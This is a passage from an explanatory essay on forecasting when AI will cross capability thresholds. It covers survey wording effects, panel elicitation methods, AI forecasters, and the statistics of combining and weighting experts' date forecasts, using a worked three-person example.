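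Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers to turn three points into a curve. The curve starts at zero today and usually stretches further towards late dates than early ones. Two numbers fix its shape, so it can't always pass through all three points. It also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent any chance that the event never happens. The researchers then averaged everyone's curves.

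Adamczewski reanalysed the survey with more flexible curves and was confident that they were an improvement, but they barely changed the combined forecast. The choice of curve could still greatly affect the probability estimated for one respondent over the next few years if all three of that respondent's answers concern later dates.

### The wording can move the date by decades

A panel can ask for a point on somebody's curve in two basic ways. It can fix the year and ask for the chance, as in "What is the chance by the start of 2030?", or fix the chance and ask for the year, as in "By what year is the chance 25%?" Ben answers 25% to the first question and 2030 to the second, so both give the same point on his curve.

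Whether a question fixes the years or the probabilities makes a large difference to real respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than people can. They randomly chose half of their respondents to estimate its probability by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimated when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years (roughly 2057, counting from 2023) and 17 years away with fixed probabilities (roughly 2040).

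The combined date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and many people took this as a sign that researchers were changing their minds about AI. The change was real, since both dates came from the same mix of wordings. But within a single survey, the two wordings gave dates more than 13 years apart, and the fixed-years wording had also given the later date in 2016 and 2022.

It isn't clear why this happens. Respondents may treat the years offered as a hint about what is reasonable, so a list ending 50 years ahead makes a distant date seem normal. They may also be reluctant to give a high probability to anything only ten years away, but willing to name a nearby year when asked for one.

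Asking for the chance that a threshold will be crossed by fixed years suits a planner who needs to know that chance before a law takes effect. A sceptic who thinks it will never be crossed can give a low chance for every year. But if the first year on the list is ten years away, the answers don't directly show how likely a crossing is in the next nine. Asking for the dates by which the chance reaches fixed probabilities lets people name dates as near or distant as they expect, though a sceptic may have no 90% date to report.

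The organizers of a small panel can ask each member for the chance by a given year and for the year when the chance reaches a given level, then point out any conflict. If Chen gives a 30% chance by 2036 but also says the chance won't reach 10% until 2036, she has to decide which answer she believes. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one of the two wordings, to avoid confusion, so no respondent had to reconcile two answers.

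The definition of the event produced an even larger gap. Some respondents answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. The median date for this was 2116, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks rather than occupations. The two events seem almost the same, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task.

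*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round and found a gap of this sort, which has appeared in every round since. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives its results.

| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
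|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that respondents asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. This second difference probably matters a lot, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

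If that explanation is right, the later date isn't necessarily the worse estimate, because it makes sense to think about the hardest case when the event requires all cases. But a newspaper that reports only 2042, or only 2098, leaves out half of what the researchers said.

People running a panel on a dangerous capability face the same choice. They could ask Ana, Ben and Chen when AI will enable a novice to make a known pathogen, or they could first ask when it will enable each step, from obtaining the material to growing the pathogen. The second version may well give later dates for the same event. Giving each version to a randomly chosen half of a larger panel would show how much the wording changes the answer.

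The survey's 2024 round was published about 21 months after people answered it, so the answers predate almost all of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The response rate was 10%, from 19,874 invitations. According to Portfolio, the survey's organizers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds names. The survey may therefore never invite these researchers. LEAP also has too few laboratory employees, but the reason there is that they reply less often.

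### Should panellists talk to each other?

LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys collect answers from people working alone. Other methods let panel members learn from each other before they settle on a forecast. Three of the best known, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF, differ mainly in how much the members talk and who produces the final answer.

Delphi, the method used in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, involves the least talking. Panel members never need to meet, because they exchange only anonymous written answers and reasons between rounds, and the organisers calculate the final figure.

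IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each member first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses the evidence and any different readings of the question. The members then privately answer again, without having to agree, and the facilitator averages the second set of answers.

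SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, requires more agreement. The members read the same file of evidence and privately give a range, a median and quartiles, much as Ben did. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and displays the curves side by side. The group discusses them and then chooses one curve to describe what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing the whole discussion. That curve doesn't have to match any member's own belief.

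For Ana, Ben and Chen, Delphi and IDEA would each end with three curves, possibly closer together than before. SHELF would end with one, so the panel would have to keep the three private curves to show readers how far apart its members had started.

For a recent Delphi study of AI risk, the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts rated 24 kinds of risk under current trends and again assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. It ran three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

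Under current trends, the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With precautions, the number fell to five. The experts weren't asked for dates, but each answer is a forecast for a fixed year. If an expert gives a risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the 10% quantile of their forecast for the catastrophe's date falls before 2030.

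The experts still disagreed about priorities after three rounds. When they named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. This is some evidence in favour of the method, since a group under strong pressure to conform would probably have agreed more.

The case for discussion is that panel members know different things, and averaging the forecasts of people who all lack the same fact doesn't correct for its absence. Before the virology forecast, one well-informed member could have told the others how good the models already were, and many of them would presumably have changed their forecast dates.

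The case for independence is that errors cancel out only if they differ. If each forecaster's median date is typically six years off and the errors are independent, the average of three medians is typically about 3.5 years off, and the average of 339 is about four months off. But if half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as trust in the same misleading benchmark, the average of 339 medians is still typically about 4.2 years off, and recruiting more people barely helps.

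Discussion can create shared errors of this sort. If Chen moves her median from 2040 to 2032 because Ana shows her a test result, the panel has gained information. But if she moves because Ana works at a famous laboratory and sounds certain, the panel has lost an independent opinion and its range has narrowed for no good reason. Nobody could tell which had happened from the final numbers alone.

People who work alone are also only partly independent, since they read the same papers and use the same models. LEAP's members can see the panel's published results too, so LEAP becomes a little like a slow Delphi once the institute starts repeating its questions.

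The IDEA protocol's order of steps seems the best compromise for forecasting when AI will reach a capability threshold. Members commit to a private forecast, share their evidence, and then make a second private forecast. The panel should keep both sets of forecasts, along with each person's reason for any change.

### AI systems as forecasters

A panel can now include AI systems as well as people. By 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a published figure will pass a given level within a few months. They are also cheap enough to run on the same question every day.

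Most questions about threshold dates are unlike the short-range questions on which forecasters build a record. Hundreds of short-range questions resolve every year, but a question about 2040 can't be scored yet. Testing a model on old long-range questions doesn't get around this, because the answers may be in its training data. Conditional questions are even harder to score. "If AI matches the top virologists, how likely is a large epidemic?" can be scored only if the condition is met, and even then one outcome is weak evidence of whether 1.5% was a good estimate.

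One study that did test dates, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. The people were told to skip any advance they recognised. They scored 0.65 for predicting when the advances would happen, and GPT-4o scored 0.54. People also answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind today's systems, so this result probably no longer describes the best AI forecasters. Repeating the experiment with current models would be a good way to check this.

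AI systems also may not be independent of the people on the panel or of each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered an AI Impacts survey question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Researchers' median answer to that question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024.

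The models' 10% offers only limited support for the researchers' later figure, because the models learned from text that includes the earlier surveys and years of argument about them, and may partly be repeating what people have already said. The models also share much of their training text, so 241 of them count as far fewer than 241 separate opinions.

For now, a panel would do better to publish AI forecasts beside its members' forecasts than to count each model as a member. If a panel of three people added ten copies of one model, and all ten gave the same date, that date would be the panel's median whatever the three people believed.

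## Combining many forecasts into one date

Ana, Ben and Chen have each given the panel a probability curve, and the panel wants to publish a single date. Depending on which common rule the panel uses to combine the curves, the chance that AI crosses the threshold before 2030 ranges from zero to 42%.

### From three curves to one

The simplest rule is the median of medians, which Gordon and Helmer used in 1964. The panel finds each member's median date, mᵢ, and publishes the middle one, median(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ). Here the medians are 2028, 2031 and 2040, so the consensus date is 2031. It would still be 2031 if Chen changed her median from 2040 to 2400. The rule therefore protects the panel from a wild answer, but the date doesn't reflect how late a serious sceptic expects the crossing.

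The panel can also take the middle date at other probabilities, which gives 2029.4 for the 10% quantile and 2032.6 for the 90% quantile. Both dates are Ben's, as is the middle median, so the panel would be publishing Ben's forecast as its own. Adamczewski points out that taking the middle probability at each date gives the same curve.

The linear pool averages the members' probabilities at each date:

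F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Fᵢ(t) is member i's probability that the threshold date is no later than t, and the weights w add up to 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes this as the usual choice in most fields. With equal weights, the calculation for the three forecasters goes like this:

1. In 2027 and 2028, only Ana's curve is rising. The pool reaches 10% when Ana's own probability is 30%, at 2027.6.
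2. At the start of 2029, Ana is at 100% and the others are at zero, so the pool is at 33%.
3. From 2029 to 2033, only Ben's curve is rising. The pool reaches 50% when Ben does, because (100% + 50% + 0%)/3 = 50%. That is at 2031.
4. From 2033 to 2035, the pool stays at 67%, since nobody expects a crossing in those two years.
5. The pool reaches 90% when Chen is at 70%, because (100% + 100% + 70%)/3 = 90%. That is at 2042.

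Quantile averaging averages the members' dates at each probability. If Qᵢ(p) is the date at which member i's probability reaches p, the panel's date is

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

The panel's median is then (2028 + 2031 + 2040)/3 = 2033. Its 10% quantile is (2027.2 + 2029.4 + 2036)/3 = 2030.9, and its 90% quantile is (2028.8 + 2032.6 + 2044)/3 = 2035.1.

| Rule | 10% quantile | Median date | 90% quantile | Chance of a crossing before 2030 |
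|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle date at each probability | 2029.4 | 2031 | 2032.6 | 25% |
| Linear pool | 2027.6 | 2031 | 2042 | 42% |
| Quantile averaging | 2030.9 | 2033 | 2035.1 | 0% |

The medians are only two years apart, but the chances of an early crossing are very different. By the start of 2030, Ana's probability is 100%, Ben's is 25% and Chen's is zero. The linear pool averages these to 42%. Quantile averaging averages dates instead. The earliest dates that the members consider possible average to 2030.3, (2027 + 2029 + 2035)/3, so the panel's probability of a crossing before then is zero, even though Ana is certain that it will have happened by the start of 2030.

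Quantile averaging can also assign probability to years that every forecaster has ruled out. Its combined curve rises evenly from 2030.3 to 2035.7, so it puts 37.5% of the probability on 2033 and 2034, even though none of the three forecasters thinks the crossing could happen in either year.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Whether this is a flaw depends on why the forecasters disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) make this argument about epidemic forecasts in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. The linear pool treats each forecast as a separate account of what might happen, so it preserves the disagreement. Quantile averaging treats each forecast as a noisy estimate of one underlying distribution, so high and low estimates cancel out.

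Quantile averaging would make sense if Ana, Ben and Chen had the same view of AI progress and their numbers differed only through carelessness. But suppose Ana thinks present methods are enough and Chen thinks the threshold requires an invention nobody has made. If one of them is right, AI will cross the threshold near 2028 or near 2040, and a forecast centred on 2033 describes that situation poorly.

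There is still a good theoretical case for quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that both rules give the same mean and that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance. (For our panel, the mean date is 2033 under both rules. The linear pool's median is earlier than its mean because Chen's late dates raise the mean more than the median.) They also tested the rules on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool had been overconfident or underconfident.

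A known weakness of the linear pool helps to explain this result. Even if every member is well calibrated, so that events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, their linear pool will be too spread out unless all their forecasts are identical. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that this excess spread grows in proportion to the members' disagreement.

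Real experts are often badly calibrated, though, and then averaging their quantiles can work worse than averaging their probabilities in a linear pool. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the two rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. Only 26% of the experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. The quantile averages failed the same test in 28 of the 49 studies, while equally weighted linear pools failed it in 2.

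Cooke's explanation is that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. The 80% ranges of Ana, Ben and Chen are 1.6, 3.2 and 8 years wide, and the quantile average's range is the average of those widths, 4.3 years. If Chen moved her whole forecast a century later, the quantile average's range would still be 4.3 years wide. A panel of overconfident people therefore gets an overconfident forecast, even when their disagreement strongly suggests that some of them are wrong.

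The economists in the study by Lichtendahl and colleagues repeatedly forecast the same few quantities, largely from the same data, so much of their disagreement may have been noise. People who forecast threshold dates answer unfamiliar questions and get little feedback, so they are probably more like Cooke's experts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles.

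Forecast dates are also hard to average because they have no upper limit. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated the number of years until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation. According to Adamczewski, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few enormous answers can make an average of dates useless. Forecasts that include a chance of "never" cause a bigger problem. If Chen gave "never" a 60% chance, she would have no median date, and neither would the quantile average. The linear pool would still have a median of 2031, but its cumulative probability would level off at 80%, with the remaining 20% on "never".

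The linear pool is therefore the better default for threshold dates, because being too cautious is a smaller problem than using a rule that can discard an early warning or fail to produce a date.

### Combining probabilities for a single year

Sometimes a panel asks only for the chance that AI will cross a threshold by a fixed date. If three forecasters answer 10%, 30% and 80%, the mean is 40% and the median is 30%.

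Another rule, the geometric mean of odds, turns each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and turns the result back into a probability with p = o/(1 + o). The three odds here are 1/9, 3/7 and 4. Their product is 0.190 and its cube root is 0.575, so the combined probability is 0.575/1.575, or 36.5%.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme probabilities than the mean is. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 1% and 10%, so the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

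That is desirable if the person who says 0.1% has good grounds for being ten times as confident. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. It calls 3.2% a bad answer and recommends the mean. If one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, which is the mean.

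Extremising goes further and pushes the combined probability away from 50%. It raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds of 0.575 become 0.436, and the probability falls from 36.5% to 30%. (It is a coincidence that this equals the median.)

Forecasters extremise an average because averaging doesn't add up what different people know. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Any average of their forecasts is 70%. But someone who had seen both pieces, and knew they were independent, would multiply the odds: 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%. An exponent of 2 gives this answer. If both forecasters had seen the *same* evidence, the correct answer would be 70%, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.

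The exponent therefore has to be estimated from past questions, and the adjustment improves forecasts when many such questions are available. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting by AI systems, cites work by Phan and colleagues that used Platt scaling, which fits this kind of adjustment to resolved questions. It improved the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, from 0.0999 to 0.0934. There is no comparable set of resolved questions about dangerous capabilities.

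The geometric mean of odds also fails when forecasters are certain. For a crossing before 2030, Ana's odds are infinite and Chen's are zero, so their product is undefined. Adamczewski had this problem throughout the survey data, because in nearly every year many respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100%. He tried replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, but the results depended heavily on the limit he chose.

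Ana puts the chance of a crossing before 2028 at 50% and the other two forecasters put it at zero, so the linear pool gives 17%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.5% if the panel replaces each zero with 1%, but only 1% if it replaces them with 0.1%. A planner's decision to prepare for an early crossing would then depend on a detail of data cleaning.

### Why a combined forecast can beat its members

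Panels combine forecasts in the hope that the result will be more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each member knows something relevant.
2. The members know different things, so they make different errors.
3. The errors fall on both sides of the truth and are of similar size.
4. The combining rule lets the errors cancel, and doesn't give most of the weight to somebody who is badly wrong.

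If all four hold, most of the error cancels and the combined date lands closer to the truth than most members' dates.

A weaker conclusion holds without any of these premises. For any set of forecasts,

(average − truth)² = mean of (forecast − truth)² − mean of (forecast − average)²

The last term measures disagreement and can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* proves a similar result for whole probability distributions. Other things being equal, the pool scores better when its members disagree more.

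The average forecast can have a smaller squared error than is typical of its members and still be less accurate than most of them. The average of the three medians is 2033. If AI crosses the threshold in 2034, Ana is wrong by six years, Ben by three and Chen by six, while the average is wrong by only one and beats all three. If AI crosses it in 2030, their errors are two, one and ten years. The average is then wrong by three years and loses to both Ana and Ben, because Chen's error is too large for the others to cancel. The formula still holds, since the members' mean squared error of 35 minus the disagreement term of 26 is 9, the square of the average's three-year error.

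Combining forecasts assumes that each panel member knows something, which may stop being true as the panel grows. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tested this in early 2026 with 173 AI forecasting bots, on questions that resolved within months. It scored them against a team of ten professional human forecasters, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond the top ten made the team less accurate.

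Shared information undermines the second premise. Suppose three forecasters start from 2035 and read the same test result, which moves each of them three years earlier, to 2032. Each then learns one more fact that justifies moving another two years, so the mean and median are both 2030. If they all learned the same fact, 2030 is the right answer. If they learned three different facts whose effects add up, someone who knew all three would answer 2026. The forecasters give the same dates in both cases, and only their written reasons would show which case it is.

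The third premise fails when forecasters share a bias, and no type of average can correct that bias. This happened with the virology panel, where most members gave dates that were years too late.

### Weighting the better forecasters

If some members are reliably better than others, equal weights waste their skill. The best-known way of setting unequal ones is Cooke's classical model, which TU Delft's *Averaging quantiles* describes as a weighted average of the experts' distributions, not of their quantiles. It is a linear pool whose weights come from a test:

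1. The analyst asks each expert for quantiles on about ten questions from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers and the expert doesn't.
2. The analyst calculates a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. If six of ten answers fall outside somebody's 90% ranges, this is about 1 in 7,000.
3. A second score, for informativeness, is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated.
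4. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. An expert can't make up for terrible accuracy with narrow ranges, because accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores.

If this process gave Ana a weight of 50%, Ben 30% and Chen 20%, the linear pool would reach 50% at the start of 2029, when Ana's forecast reaches 100%. The consensus date would move from 2031 to 2029, and the chance of a crossing before 2030 would rise from 42% to 57.5%.

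In Cooke's 49 studies, performance weighting had the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 40, equal weighting in 5 and quantile averaging in 4. But Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to compare the methods, which favours performance weighting. On the test of statistical accuracy alone, performance weighting failed in 3 studies and equal weighting in 2.

Panels that forecast AI thresholds mostly can't run this test, because few thresholds have been crossed under agreed criteria. They could use short-range questions instead, but skill at those may not carry over to distant dates, and giving half the weight to the wrong person could make the forecast worse.

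Even with plenty of resolved questions, the gain from weighting can be small. Estimates of who is better are so noisy that a simple unweighted combination often beats a weighted one, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. A forum post by a Metaculus employee, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, looked at 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The five forecasters with the best records did worse as a group than everybody else combined. Groups of the top 20 or more did beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but never clearly beat the whole crowd.

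The crowd's forecast in that comparison was a median, so the result is also evidence that simple medians are hard to beat. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* offers some theoretical support, showing that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median of their probabilities is better calibrated than the mean. The median is less spread out, which corrects some of the linear pool's underconfidence.

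The median isn't always the best choice, though. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that most of the methods they compared had similar accuracy, but that most outperformed both the simple average and the median. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a forecast that gave more weight to people with better records and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, slightly better than the ordinary crowd forecast's 0.108.

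### Weighting recent forecasts

Metaculus now weights forecasts only by how recent they are. According to Metaculus, the platform keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight. The platform also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster reaffirms it or has changed that setting.

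The platform publishes the weighted median for yes-or-no questions and a weighted linear pool for numerical questions. Date questions use the same kind of input as numerical ones, so the platform presumably publishes a linear pool for them too.

The order in which people update can affect the date considerably. With three forecasters, the weights are about 22%, 33% and 45%, from the earliest forecast to the latest. If Chen forecast first, then Ben, then Ana, the linear pool's median is 2029.6. If Ana forecast first and Chen last, it is 2032.4. Giving later forecasts more weight is sensible if they reflect new evidence, but not if they were simply entered later.

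Other rules are meant to separate the two cases. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) estimate when the distribution of forecasts changed and use that estimate to weight a median. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reconstructs the consensus method of the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. That method gives more weight to people who update often, drops older forecasts and then recalibrates the result.

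### What the AI panels publish

LEAP's headline figures are medians of the experts' own medians, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI is one such figure. For questions that ask people to divide 100% among several scenarios, LEAP uses means, because medians might not add up to 100%. It also fits a curve to each expert's answers and combines the curves in a linear pool, but uses the pool mainly for charts and for analysing disagreement.

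Grace and colleagues took their headline dates from a linear pool of fitted curves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, fitted the same family of curves but built the group's curve from the median of their shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. This gave different forecasts from Grace and colleagues' method, and the resulting curve need not resemble any respondent's.

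| Panel | How it combines forecasts |
|---|---|
| LEAP | Median of medians; means for scenario questions |
| AI Impacts survey | Linear pool of fitted curves |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Curve with the median shape and the median scale |
| Metaculus | Median (yes or no) or linear pool (numbers), weighted towards recent forecasts |

Two panels can therefore publish different dates even if their members believe the same things. The difference is largest when opinion is lopsided. When Adamczewski compared the two rules on the researchers' answers, the median probability was lower than the linear pool's for early years and higher for late years. Most respondents gave full automation almost no chance by 2040, but a minority gave it a high chance.

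Suppose five forecasters put the chance that AI crosses a threshold before 2030 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 60%. The median is 2%, and the mean, or linear pool, is 21%. A government that sees only the median would have little reason to hurry, even though two of the five forecasters put the chance at 40% or more. A panel that prefers medians for its headline date should still publish the linear pool's probabilities for the next few years.

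## What the range around the date measures

A panel usually prints a range beside its consensus date. This may be the spread of the members' medians, the range of the pooled forecast or the statistical error of the group's median, and all three can look alike on the page. Readers tend to take the range for the period in which the event will probably happen, but it often measures something else.

The median forecasts of Ana, Ben and Chen run from 2028 to 2040. This spread measures how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. If Chen widened her own range from ten years to twenty but kept her median at 2040, the spread would stay the same.

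The pooled forecast's range covers both disagreement and uncertainty. The linear pool's 80% range runs from 2027.6 to 2042, more than fourteen years. It is the only one of the three ranges with a stated probability that the event will fall inside it.

The statistical error of the group's median estimates how much the median would change with a different sample of experts. Suppose the panel has 300 members, 100 with each of the three forecasts. If a second panel of 300 came at random from a large population with the same mix of views, its median would be 2031 practically every time, because any other result would need at least half of the members to share Ana's view or at least half to share Chen's. The mean of the members' individual medians would vary slightly, with a 95% interval from 2032.4 to 2033.6. That interval is narrow because the panel is large, and it does not show that anybody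 knows the date to within a year. Recruiting 30,000 people would narrow it further, but Ana's and Chen's forecasts would still be twelve years apart.

### Published examples

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) gives several ranges for one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members what share of US work hours people would do with help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert answered 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024.

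| Range | Work hours in 2030 | Ana, Ben and Chen | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the members' medians | 9% to 30% | 2028 to 2040 (all three medians) | Disagreement |
| Median member's own quartiles | 9% to 28% | 2030 to 2032 | A typical person's uncertainty |
| Middle half of the pooled forecast | 7.3% to 34.6% | 2028.5 to 2037.5 | Both |

The experts' disagreement about work hours happens to give almost the same range as the typical expert's uncertainty, but for Ana, Ben and Chen, one range is six times as wide as the other.

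When the institute writes that the median expert gives a 25% chance of 9% or less, it means that 9% is the median of all the experts' 25% quantiles. It calculates the upper figure the same way from the 75% quantiles, so the resulting range may not match any single expert's. The institute warns readers not to treat the range as an ordinary confidence interval, and gives a similar warning about its charts of experts' medians.

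Charts can also fail to show how opinion is distributed. Earlier charts of the AI Impacts survey drew a random subset of respondents' curves, which made it hard to tell how common each view was. Adamczewski instead shaded the band containing the middle half of the curves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example of a statistical error on a date. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. The best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, closing the gap of 0.020 takes about fifteen months, so the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

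This error is for a trend line rather than a panel's median, but it has a similar limitation. It accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that progress will depart from a straight line.

### How much of the range is disagreement

The variance of a forecast is the average squared distance of the date from its mean. For a linear pool, it splits exactly into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the disagreement between people's forecasts.

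Let μᵢ and σᵢ² be the mean and variance of member i's distribution, wᵢ the member's weight, and μ the weighted average of the members' means. Drawing a date from the linear pool amounts to picking a member at random, according to the weights, and then drawing a date T from that member's distribution. The distance from the pool's mean is

T − μ = (T − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

and its square is

(T − μ)² = (T − μᵢ)² + 2(T − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ) + (μᵢ − μ)²

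Now average over member i's distribution. The first term becomes σᵢ². The middle term becomes zero, because member i's dates average μᵢ. The last term doesn't depend on T, so it stays as it is. Averaging over the members then gives

Var(T) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of each person's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between people. Statisticians call this decomposition the law of total variance.

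A belief spread evenly over L years has a variance of L²/12. With equal weights, the three forecasters' figures are:

| Forecaster | Years covered | Variance within | Mean date | Distance from 2033 | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.33 | 2028 | −5 | 25 |
| Ben | 4 | 1.33 | 2031 | −2 | 4 |
| Chen | 10 | 8.33 | 2040 | +7 | 49 |
| Average | | 3.3 | 2033 | | 26 |

The total variance is 29.3 (in years squared), of which disagreement makes up 26, or 89%. Ana, Ben and Chen are each fairly sure of a period, and since the periods don't overlap, at least two of them are wrong. If three people all spread their belief evenly over the same nineteen years, their pooled forecast would have about the same variance, but none of it would come from disagreement. They would need new evidence to narrow their range, while Ana, Ben and Chen might make more progress by finding out why they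 differ.

The split is more even among LEAP's forecasts. Across all the questions in the first three waves that allowed a range, the institute attributes 49% of the variance to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The balance varies by question. For work hours, experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement made up 59% of the variance for 2030 and 52% for 2040.

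These percentages depend partly on the curves the institute fitted. Each expert gave only three points, the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The institute fitted a beta distribution where the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution where it has only one. Half of each person's probability lies below the 25% point or above the 75% point, where the curve's shape is an assumption. Variance is sensitive to those tails because it squares distances from the mean. If an analyst knew only the quartiles of Ana, Ben and Chen and fitted a bell curve to each person's, the average variance within a person would rise from 3.3 to 5.5, and the share due to disagreement would fall from 89% to 83%.

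The split also depends on who is on the panel and how much weight each person gets. Without Chen, the total variance drops from 29.3 to 3.1, and disagreement makes up 73% of what remains. LEAP's pool uses weights that correct for uneven response, and different weights would change the split somewhat.

LEAP's 49% and 51% come only from questions about a quantity in a fixed year, such as a percentage or a sum of money. The even split may not hold for threshold dates, because a few experts who expect an event in the distant future can greatly increase the disagreement about its date.

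### The dates from LEAP's Wave 8

LEAP did ask for dates in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

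By LEAP's usual convention, the years 2039 and 2065 are the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles, so the range between them leaves out disagreement among the experts. For work hours in 2030 and drug sales in 2040, the middle half of the pooled forecast, which includes that disagreement, was about 1.4 times as wide as the median expert's range. If that also held for AGI, the middle half of the pooled forecast would span roughly 36 years instead of 26.

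A date conditional on AI ever crossing the threshold also leaves out the chance that it never will. Suppose Chen again gives "never" a 60% chance but keeps her dates for the case where AI does cross the threshold. Asked when that will happen *if* it ever does, she still answers 2040. The panel's conditional median and ranges don't change, even though its average probability that AI will ever cross the threshold has fallen from 100% to 80%.

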